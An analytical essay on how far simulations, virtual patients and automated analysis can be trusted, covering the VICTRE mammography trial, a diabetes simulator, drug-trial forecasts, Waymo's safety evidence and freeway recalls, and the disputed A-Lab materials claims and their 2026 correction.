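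The researchers made the images by tracing X-rays through the tissue, choosing each path at random according to the known physics of how X-rays scatter. They modelled the X-ray source and detector on the specifications of the Siemens machine. Siemens keeps its method of building the slices secret, so the researchers used a standard one.

Finally, 30 computer readers examined the images. Each reader was a statistical program trained on 100 pairs of images with and without a lesion. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that the readers were given the lesion's shape and location in advance. They did not have to search for it, so their task was easier than a radiologist's.

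Both trials scored readers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader finds a random case with a lesion more suspicious than a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| | Human trial (326 women, 31 radiologists) | VICTRE (2,986 virtual patients, 30 computer readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
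| Tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.043 (0.017) | 0.059 (0.006) |
| Gain, masses | 0.065 (0.017) | 0.090 (0.008) |
| Gain, calcium specks | −0.047 (0.032) | 0.027 (0.004) |

Badano and colleagues conclude that regulators would have reached a similar decision from the simulated evidence. They estimate that the simulated trial, VICTRE, used about a third of the resources of the human trial, and it exposed nobody to radiation.

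### Agreement with a known answer

The agreement is evidence for the simulator, but the researchers knew how the human trial had come out and could have adjusted the simulation until it matched. To guard against this, they did not analyse tomosynthesis performance while developing the models, and they fixed the models before the pilot stage. They also published all the code and data. The results table shows none of these precautions, and without them the match would be much weaker evidence.

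The researchers adjusted the lesions until the readers' scores on ordinary mammograms were similar to published ones. The mammography score is therefore partly an input, and only the gain from tomosynthesis is a prediction. The overall gain also depends on how hard the chosen lesions are to see. For masses in extremely dense breasts, the mammography score was 0.679 and tomosynthesis added 0.124. In fatty breasts, the mammography score was already 0.972, which left little room to improve, and tomosynthesis added 0.024.

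Errors can also cancel out. Telling the readers where to look made their task easier than a radiologist's, while the 5 mm lesions probably made it harder, since only 29 of the 134 lesions in the human trial were smaller than 10 mm. A match in the final number cannot show that either choice was realistic. Checks on the separate steps are more useful here. Badano and colleagues made some and found, for example, that the simulated radiation doses were within 15% of those in the human trial.

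The human trial's result was fairly easy to match, because its standard error made any simulated gain from about 0.01 to 0.08 statistically compatible with it. VICTRE's standard error is much smaller, but it covers only chance variation among virtual patients and readers, not a possible shared error in the simulator.

I think the biggest gap is that VICTRE replicated a trial in which the new device, tomosynthesis, did better than the old one. A simulator that always favoured tomosynthesis would have passed the same test. To rule that out, somebody would have to replicate a trial in which the new device did no better than the old one.

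The calcium specks come closest to such a test, and for them the two trials had opposite results. Radiologists did worse with tomosynthesis, though the difference could easily be chance, while the computer readers did better. If both trials were measuring the same thing, a disagreement this large would occur only about 2% of the time, but it is less surprising given that it is one of several comparisons.

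Badano and colleagues conclude from the simulated result that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" mammography on calcium specks. But they also note that virtual patients do not move, so small specks may look sharper than they would in a real image, and that the human trial defined calcified lesions more broadly. The simulation could be right and the small human sample misleading, but we can't tell from their agreement on the overall result.

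A single replication also covers only one pair of machines. Badano and colleagues say that the findings do not apply directly to other systems, and that simulated trials should complement human trials and make them smaller. Other simulated trials would strengthen the case for simulation, and CVIT, a research centre at Duke University, reports that its virtual lung-screening trial reproduced important trends from real studies.

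### A simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin to control their blood sugar. An artificial pancreas helps control it with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin can be fatal, so a developer needs evidence about a new algorithm before trying it on patients.

The University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator of type 1 diabetes for testing medical devices. Its equations describe how sugar moves from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and how insulin lowers the level there. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, its developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing the values in the equations from distributions that describe people with the disease. They also simulated the errors of real sensors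 and pumps. The simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds.

In 2008 the FDA accepted tests on simulated patients as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control algorithms. Developers still had to run human trials. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable, and rule out poor designs.

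The early simulator's developers had validated it only for single meals, as *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* explains, but researchers wanted to simulate whole days. Real patients respond to insulin differently over the day, and many have a rise in blood sugar around dawn. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. An algorithm could therefore have kept all 300 virtual patients healthy and still given a real patient the wrong dose at breakfast.

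Adding more virtual patients would not have exposed the problem, because they would have lacked the same daily rhythm too. But anyone who read the equations could see that it was missing. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* lists the missing rhythm among its working assumptions and warns that it limits what simulations of several meals can show. A 2017 version of the simulator added the rhythm, and its simulated days closely matched readings from patients' glucose monitors.

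I don't think the flaw makes the FDA's decision a mistake. An algorithm that cannot handle one simulated meal safely is not ready for patients, and one that passed still had to pass a closely watched human trial. The simulator would have been a poor substitute for that trial.

### Matching the checks to the risk

This reasoning is the basis of V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives manufacturers a framework that draws on the standard. The FDA's seven steps for AI in drug development, described earlier, apply the same concepts of context of use and model risk.

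Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. For VICTRE, a programmer could send simulated X-rays through a plain block of material and compare the result with a hand calculation. Verification can't show that the equations are the right ones. The diabetes simulator could have solved its equations perfectly and still produced the same curve at every meal.

Validation means comparing the model with reality, using reference measurements that resemble the intended use. A manufacturer might put a plastic test object containing specks of known size through both the real machine and the simulated one. Such a test is more useful the more closely it matches the question being asked. For example, data from single meals are a good check on a simulation of lunch but provide little evidence about the accuracy of a whole-day simulation.

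An uncertainty analysis shows how much a result could change because its inputs aren't known exactly. In VICTRE, researchers could vary the size and density of the lesions over a realistic range and report the resulting range of gains. If tomosynthesis performed better across the whole range, the choice of lesion would matter much less.

How much of this work a manufacturer should do depends on the model risk. If a company used VICTRE only to plan the size of a human trial, a wrong answer might waste money or leave the trial too small, but radiologists would still test the machine. If the company submitted VICTRE as its only clinical evidence, a wrong answer could lead to missed cancers. I doubt the single replication would be enough to justify replacing a trial, though it might be enough for planning one.

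This framework has no universal score at which a model becomes credible. A score strict enough for replacing a trial would be too strict for planning one. A common objection is that this leaves too much to judgement, and it is a real drawback for manufacturers, who want to know in advance what will satisfy a reviewer.

The FDA's guidance covers models built on physics or on a known biological mechanism. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine learning. One likely reason is that a trained model has no equations for a reviewer to compare with known physics. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI is about drugs, so a trained model that generates images for testing a scanner falls outside both documents.

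### Synthetic mammograms from trained models

*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026), a study by FDA researchers, compared two sets of synthetic mammograms with real ones from American patients. One set came from a model trained on Swedish mammograms and the other from a different type of model trained on Vietnamese ones. The researchers reduced each image to a list of numerical features and measured how much each synthetic set overlapped with the real one, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The Swedish-trained model scored 0.76. The Vietnamese-trained model scored 0.41, and its images were clustered in a small part of the range covered by the real ones. The difference could come from the patients, the type of model, or both.

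Simulating the physics doesn't guarantee variety either. Kahaki and colleagues also examined 1,000 head scans with contrast dye, which a physics-based simulator had produced from variations on one detailed digital head. The scans covered only a narrow part of the brightness range seen in real patients, and brightness was the only feature used for that comparison.

Poor synthetic images do less harm in training than in testing. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies and found that adding synthetic images to real training data raised classification accuracy by a median of 4.3%. Training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. The developer can detect this worse performance by testing the finished product on real patients. If the test images are synthetic too,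 no later step will reveal the fault. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, 2024) therefore sets stricter requirements for test data.

A method published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 is meant to help with this. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes how statisticians at Virginia Tech and three other universities compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data in a study involving different radiation doses. They combined statistics with computational topology, which measures the shape of data. In an image, for example, topology can describe how bright patches join and where gaps open between them as the brightness cut-off changes. Two images with the same average brightness can differ greatly in these patterns. The team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for reviewing devices.

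The team wants a trial on synthetic images to reach the same conclusion as a trial on people. This is the right aim, but similarity between synthetic and real images is only indirect evidence that a trial would achieve it. The two sets could match in overall structure but differ in the sharpness of specks a fifth of a millimetre wide, and that difference might decide which machine performs better. A statistical test can also miss a difference when there are too few real images, so an evaluator needs to know how large a difference the test would reliably have detected.

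Real images are hardest to get where synthetic ones would be most useful. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (2023) gives the example of radiation dose. Researchers cannot ethically X-ray the same woman repeatedly to see how image quality changes with dose, but they can X-ray a simulated breast as often as they like. They could check the simulation at the doses patients normally receive, but would have to rely on the physics at other doses. Having that physics is an advantage over a trained model, whose training data may include no images at those doses.

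### Forecasting drug trials with virtual patients

Some companies now use virtual patients to predict whether a drug will work in a human trial. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a Copenhagen firm, BioinvestGPT, that shared forecasts of several prominent trials in July, before the results were known. By October the firm had correctly predicted five out of six.

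It had correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, and disappointing results for three other drugs. One of the three was Novartis's del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy. Novartis's chief executive had expected its annual sales to peak at $5 billion, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. The wrong forecast was for another Novartis drug, pelacarsen, which the firm expected to succeed.

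Sharing the forecasts early is a good defence against hidden selection, but it still matters who chose the six trials, because BioinvestGPT has made forecasts for many others.

The larger problem is that someone can build a good record just by always predicting failure. Only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, so somebody who predicted failure for six random candidates would have an 84% chance of being right at least five times, without knowing anything about the drugs.

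That comparison is too harsh on BioinvestGPT, because the 12% includes candidates that fail early, and drugs in late-stage trials succeed more often. A fairer comparison is with predicting failure for all six trials, which would have been right four times if a weak benefit from one heart drug counts as a failure. BioinvestGPT was right five times. It predicted three successes, and picking three of the six at random as successes would have matched its score 20% of the time.

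A method that is right 80% of the time is only about 1.5 times as likely to get five out of six forecasts right as one that is right two-thirds of the time. It would be about 55 times as likely to get 50 out of 60 right. The firm may well have a useful method, but six forecasts are too few to tell.

More forecasts of failure will be weaker evidence than they seem. BioinvestGPT predicts that two lupus trials of Biogen's litifilimab will fail. Diana Gallagher, a head of clinical development at Biogen, told Beasley that only two biologic drugs have been approved for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from past trials could be biased towards predicting failure. A correct forecast of success in such a field would be much stronger evidence.

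After pelacarsen failed, BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said the firm had got the mechanism wrong. The simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug acts on. An outside expert who examined the model beforehand might have spotted the omission, as users of the diabetes simulator noticed its missing daily rhythm.

Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another simulation company, says human trials will always be necessary, but he expects that within a few years it will probably be unethical to run one that is likely to fail. He has a point, because patients in a failed trial take risks for a drug that does not help them. But if companies cancel the trials that a model predicts will fail, nobody will find out which of those drugs would have worked. To keep measuring the model's mistakes, a company would have to run some of those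 trials anyway and tell the patients who enrol what the model predicted.

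## Simulated driving and the approval of self-driving cars

A drug trial can usually show within a few years whether a drug helps, because most of its patients provide a useful measurement. Test drives reveal far less about how often a self-driving car will kill someone, because road deaths are rare. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each one. A maker could test a car for years, see no deaths, and still not know whether it was safer than a human driver.

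### How many miles it takes

A car that kills people exactly as often as human drivers do would cause three deaths on average over 300 million miles, and would have a chance of e^−3, or about 5%, of causing none. A maker therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death before it can say, at the usual 95% confidence, that its car is safer than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take nearly 14 years.

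Most good cars would fail this test, since even a car twice as safe as a human driver would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. If the car were only 20% safer than a human driver, the maker would need more than 10 billion miles of driving for a good chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet over 450 years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made calculations of this kind in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But Waymo accumulated those miles by putting the cars into service, and the next version of its software will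 start with no miles of its own.

### What a simulator adds and what it can miss

A simulator can put a car through more near-crashes in a day than a test driver would face in a lifetime. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo chose them mainly by analysing its own driving data and working systematically through the relevant kinds of conflict. The company compared its software with a model of a human driver responding to the same dangers.

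The paper also shows why a total can mislead. One software release had more simulated collisions than the release before it. Waymo's testers traced the increase to more cautious driving, in which the car slowed down where the earlier release would have passed. The release still met the acceptance criteria, so they made no further changes. Someone told only that it met the criteria would not have known that collisions had increased.

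Waymo also uses simulation to find out what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers start the simulated car at the position and speed it had just before the takeover and let the software continue. They then check whether its path overlaps the recorded position of anyone else. But if the software brakes harder than the test driver did, the recorded car behind keeps to its original path and passes through the simulated one. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo has to replace the recording with a model of that driver, and whether the simulation shows a crash then depends on the model.

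Such models are hard to get right. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared real crashes with crashes generated by several programs. Road users in the real crashes braked harder as the collision approached, but in the crashes from two of the programs they mostly accelerated into the conflict. The paper promotes a rival program, so its choice of comparisons may favour that program. The fault it describes is still serious, because software that does well against drivers who speed up may have learned little about the far more common driver who notices late and brakes.

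Simulated sensing is another weak point. Some simulations give the driving software a list of objects and their positions, which tests its decisions but not its ability to detect objects such as traffic cones. Others generate artificial camera and laser readings, which may lack the glare, spray and dirt of a real road.

Simulated tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. Waymo checked its list of scenarios against simulated collisions from drives in which a test driver had taken over. This check could reveal a missing type of conflict, but only if test drivers had already met it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to the recall notice *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), the software could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness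 Determinations* (2020) had already acknowledged that neither simulation alone nor driving alone could justify a confident decision to release a car.

### The UN regulation

The first international regulation for fully driverless systems combines both kinds of testing with checks on the maker. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks such rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so it was probably not yet in force in early December. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only when that country adds it to its own rules.

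Assessors audit the maker's safety management system, its arrangements for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the vehicle's life. They might ask who at the company learns that a car has driven into a lane closed for roadworks, and whether that person can stop a software release. The maker must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in it might be that the car stays out of closed lanes.

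Much of the evidence for that claim will come from a simulator. The rules require credible test methods, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, so the maker must also justify trusting its simulation tools. The reasoning is the same as in the standards for physics-based models of medical devices. An assessor could set out cones on a test track, drive the car towards them, and compare its braking with a simulation of the same drive. This works only for situations that are safe to stage, but the simulator's accuracy matters most for situations too dangerous to test this way.

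Track and road tests then provide results from outside the simulator. A track test can repeat one layout of cones exactly, while a road test exposes the car to layouts that nobody planned. After approval, the maker must keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting what happens. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the same elements in the proposal for the parallel regulation.

Much of this is management-based regulation, so a firm could still make good plans and then not carry them out. The physical tests and monitoring offer some protection against that. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the beginning of a framework but said they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.

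### Re-running fatal crashes

Waymo has used simulation to test whether its software would have prevented deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the software in place of one of the drivers. The technology news site techyes (2023) reports that the study covered dozens of crashes over nearly a decade. Waymo says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

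The 82% is the more informative figure. Many fatal crashes start with someone speeding, drunk or distracted, and almost any software that obeys the speed limit and monitors the road would avoid starting them, so a perfect score in the initiating role does little to separate excellent software from mediocre software. Responding to another driver's mistake is a harder test, although the result depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed the other vehicle's movements.

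The study also included only cases in which a human driver had crashed, so it could count the crashes that the software would prevent but not the new ones it would cause. To find those, researchers would have to run the software through ordinary situations that people handle without trouble, such as a lane with cones across it.

### What 271 million miles show

Road results cover both kinds of crash. Waymo compares its driverless record in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with a human benchmark. The last column is calculated from the human rate, using the same method as for deaths above.

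| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Miles with no such crash needed to beat the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 14 million |

The reductions are far too large to be chance, but Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. Given the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, even a record with no deaths would just miss the 95% standard.

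Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raised the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The airbag figures show the same reduction with no such adjustment, which suggests the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment.

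The benchmark still has a large effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own injury rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the gap between the percentages comes from the human rates, which are 6.71 and 2.49.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety organisation, made their own comparison, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They started from crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. Companies report far smaller bumps than people do, so the researchers then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736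 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

That is close to Waymo's own 82%, but the two studies are not independent, because both use the same federal reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. IIHS did decide separately which crashes to count. Its results also vary more, with an overall crash rate 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, of the University of Michigan's transport institute, as saying that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparison with human crash rates.

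### Closed lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

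Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing software to detect and avoid closed construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In the Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

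Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes how Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Three days later, the three cars entered the closure. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days, so another within three days would have been unsurprising if the update had made no difference. One night is too little evidence to conclude that the update made no difference, but it shows that the update had not solved the problem.

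On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns cars that do not stay stopped when a police officer signals them to, and Rivers reports that this problem had no fix by the end of the month.

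None of this contradicts the 82% figure. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways. A car that drives past cones without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, however close it comes to a road worker.

The danger would be hard to see in an average even if the average covered freeways and some of those incidents had ended in crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars drove one mile in every 100,000 alongside a closed lane, or about 2,700 miles in all, and injured people there at 100 times the average rate for human drivers. That would add about one injury crash to a total of roughly 180, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. Most passengers would be safer than with a human driver, but road crews would face the extra risk.

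Shared error also occurs in the product itself, Waymo's cars. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not, but cars running the same software are likely to misread it in the same way.

### Outcomes in service and audits beforehand

Many people would still give the road results far more weight than any audit. After seeing an earlier set of Waymo's figures, CleanTechnica wrote that it was hard not to say robotaxis should operate everywhere. There is a good argument for this view, since a safety case is a prediction and 271 million miles of driving test it. Delay also causes harm if the car is safer than the drivers it would replace. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing a slightly safer car early prevented more harm than waiting for a much better one.

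Regulators can measure outcomes only after people have been exposed to the risk. If a new self-driving car killed people twice as often as human drivers do, it would have to cover about 800 million miles before regulators could reliably detect this from deaths alone. By then it would have killed about 16 people instead of eight. Injury crashes would give a much earlier warning. At twice the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 16 of them would occur in about 2 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in roughly a week or less. But people would still be hurt before that warning came, and when a company first sends its cars onto freeways, a good record on city streets cannot replace crash data from freeways. At that point, the simulations, track tests and safety case are most of the evidence a regulator has.

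Waymo says it uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to decide before each release whether its cars are safe enough. It then uses the road data to check that process. The check would be stronger if companies recorded their simulators' predictions in advance. If a simulator predicted one entry into a closed lane a year and the fleet had eight in five weeks, engineers would know that the simulator was wrong about roadworks, and a regulator could give less weight to its other results on them. A company can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction by starting with a few cars on a few roads and adding more as the results come in.

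Monitoring of this kind depends on what companies have to report. American rules require them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS says this makes it impossible to know how often any company's cars crash, except Waymo's. Crash reports would also miss most of the closed-lane entries, because the cars hit nothing. Regulators would need to require companies to report those entries too.

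## The robot laboratory that reported 41 new materials

Waymo can check its simulator against what happens on the road, but a different problem arises when software interprets real measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, mixes and bakes powders and X-rays the results. A program then infers which compounds each powder contains. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Within four months, a group of chemists had examined the published X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

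### From predicted compound to verdict

A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. According to the corrected version of the paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the researchers started with entries missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystals known from experiments. They kept those that should be stable or very nearly so, then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or a dataset of published recipes, and anything that would react with air. From the remaining 146 candidates, they picked the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

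For each target, a model trained on recipes from about 24,000 publications proposed up to five recipes, mostly by basing the ingredients on those used for a similar known compound. A second model chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it for eight minutes. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab stopped work on that target. Otherwise, another program used the results of the failed reactions to choose new ingredients or temperatures. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about six per target.

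The X-ray step relies on diffraction. Atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals, so X-rays reflect strongly only at certain angles, where the waves from successive layers reinforce one another. A plot of intensity against angle shows these reflections as a row of peaks. Their positions depend on the size and symmetry of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are at which points within it. If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks all appear on the same plot.

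Chemists often analyse such a plot by Rietveld refinement. They guess which crystal structures are present, calculate the pattern those structures would produce, and adjust details such as the spacing and the proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This finds the best version of their guess, but it can't show whether a guess nobody tried would have fitted better.

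A-Lab automated both parts of this work. A neural network proposed the compounds, and a second program did the refinement. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program by rewarding it for reducing the misfit between the calculated and measured patterns. They trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others. That is very little data for a program used to assess dozens of chemically different targets.

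### Four kinds of error

The critics, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, examined A-Lab's 41 materials and two more that its researchers had obtained by reworking failed samples by hand. In seven of these 43, the target made up less than half of the product. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports at least one error in 35 of the other 36.

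| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 | How an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often with strong peaks unexplained | 18 | Look at the published plots |
| Structure file differs from the predicted structure | 8 | Compare the file with the database entry |
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 | Calculate the pattern for a disordered version too, and compare both with the data |
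| Compound already reported | 3 | Search the literature |

Many samples had more than one error. For a compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen (Ba2ZrSnO6), the published fit left several obvious peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients.

The most common error concerns atomic order. Two metals with similar atoms can often occupy the same positions in a crystal. The crystal is ordered if each metal has its own positions, and disordered if the two are scattered among them at random. Leeman and colleagues found that 24 of the 36 targets were ordered versions of known disordered compounds, and they found no evidence in the data of that order.

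This error probably began before A-Lab mixed any powder. Standard quantum calculations put a whole atom at each position and have difficulty with a position that is half one metal and half another, so the Materials Project lists only ordered crystals. Searching it for entries missing from the ICSD will therefore tend to find known disordered materials, listed as if their atoms were ordered. Because the targets share this source of error, taking more of them from the same database would not reduce it.

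Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab probably made three of its targets as predicted, but other researchers had already reported all three. One of these reports, which described a natural mineral, came out after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper, so the verdict that A-Lab discovered nothing new is a little harsh for that material.

### The missing peaks of Mg3NiO4

One of the two samples reworked by hand was Mg3NiO4, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. Its predicted crystal has the same layout as table salt, with metal atoms in one set of positions and oxygen atoms in the other. Nickel fills a quarter of the metal positions in a regular repeating pattern, and magnesium fills the rest.

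This order should produce extra peaks, including one at an angle of about 21.1°. At that angle, reflections from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step. They cancel if nickel and magnesium are scattered at random, because the layers are then the same on average. If the metals are in order, some layers contain more nickel than others, so the reflections don't fully cancel and a peak appears. The published pattern has no such peak.

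A disordered crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years, explains the pattern better. The two oxides can mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms across in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) In the structure file for A-Lab's sample it is 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way between them. The powder therefore seems to have had the intended composition, one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, without the predicted order. Leeman and colleagues add that a different recipe might still produce the ordered crystal.

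Szymanski and colleagues disclosed all of this. Their structure file showed the metals as disordered, and they explained in their paper that when the automated fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern by hand with a disordered version of the target. So people made this error, not the software. They changed the prediction to match the result and still counted the result as a success.

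The process records contained another clue. The supplement lists the reactions that A-Lab had worked out for itself, and in one of them magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combine to form MgNiO2, the known disordered compound with which Leeman and colleagues compared the sample. The corrected supplement also cites a 1992 paper in which researchers made the mixture with one part nickel to three parts magnesium.

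### The correction

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The re-analysis upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped the 41st because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones, although the copy in the PubMed Central archive still has a one-line summary that refers to 41 novel compounds.

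The success rates in the table below range from 71% to zero, mainly because the two sides count different things.

| Who is counting | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | The analysis finds the target, even as a minority of the product | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| Leeman and colleagues | A-Lab probably made the predicted compound | 3 of 58 | 5% |
| Leeman and colleagues, stricter | It made the compound, and nobody had published it before | 0 of 58 | 0% |
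| Corrected paper | The pattern cannot be fitted well without the target, ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 | 63% |
| Corrected paper, with two samples reworked by hand | The same | 38 of 57 | 67% |

The corrected paper also gives a rate of 70%, which excludes three failed targets whose calculated stability was probably wrong. That figure is a guess at what better predictions would achieve, since it leaves out failures after the results are known.

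Leeman and colleagues found errors in 35 of 36 samples, and the re-analysis in the correction upheld 36 of 40, but the two groups of 36 are different. Leeman and colleagues counted the samples that were supposedly more than half target material, including two that people had reworked. The 36 in the correction include samples with a lower yield and leave out the reworked ones.

The re-analysis improved on the original. Szymanski and colleagues checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern and compared the fits, as Leeman and colleagues had asked. They also had the original measurements, while the critics had worked from curves traced off the published plots. The critics say their fits are not definitive, and they did not refit all 43 patterns. Where the critics name the exact mixture in a sample, the new analysis may well be better.

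But the re-analysis doesn't answer the most common objection. It was a search for known compounds "other than the target", and the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as the target. A disordered mixture that chemists have known for decades therefore counts as a success rather than a rival explanation. Mg3NiO4 is still among the 38, although there is no evidence that it has the predicted order.

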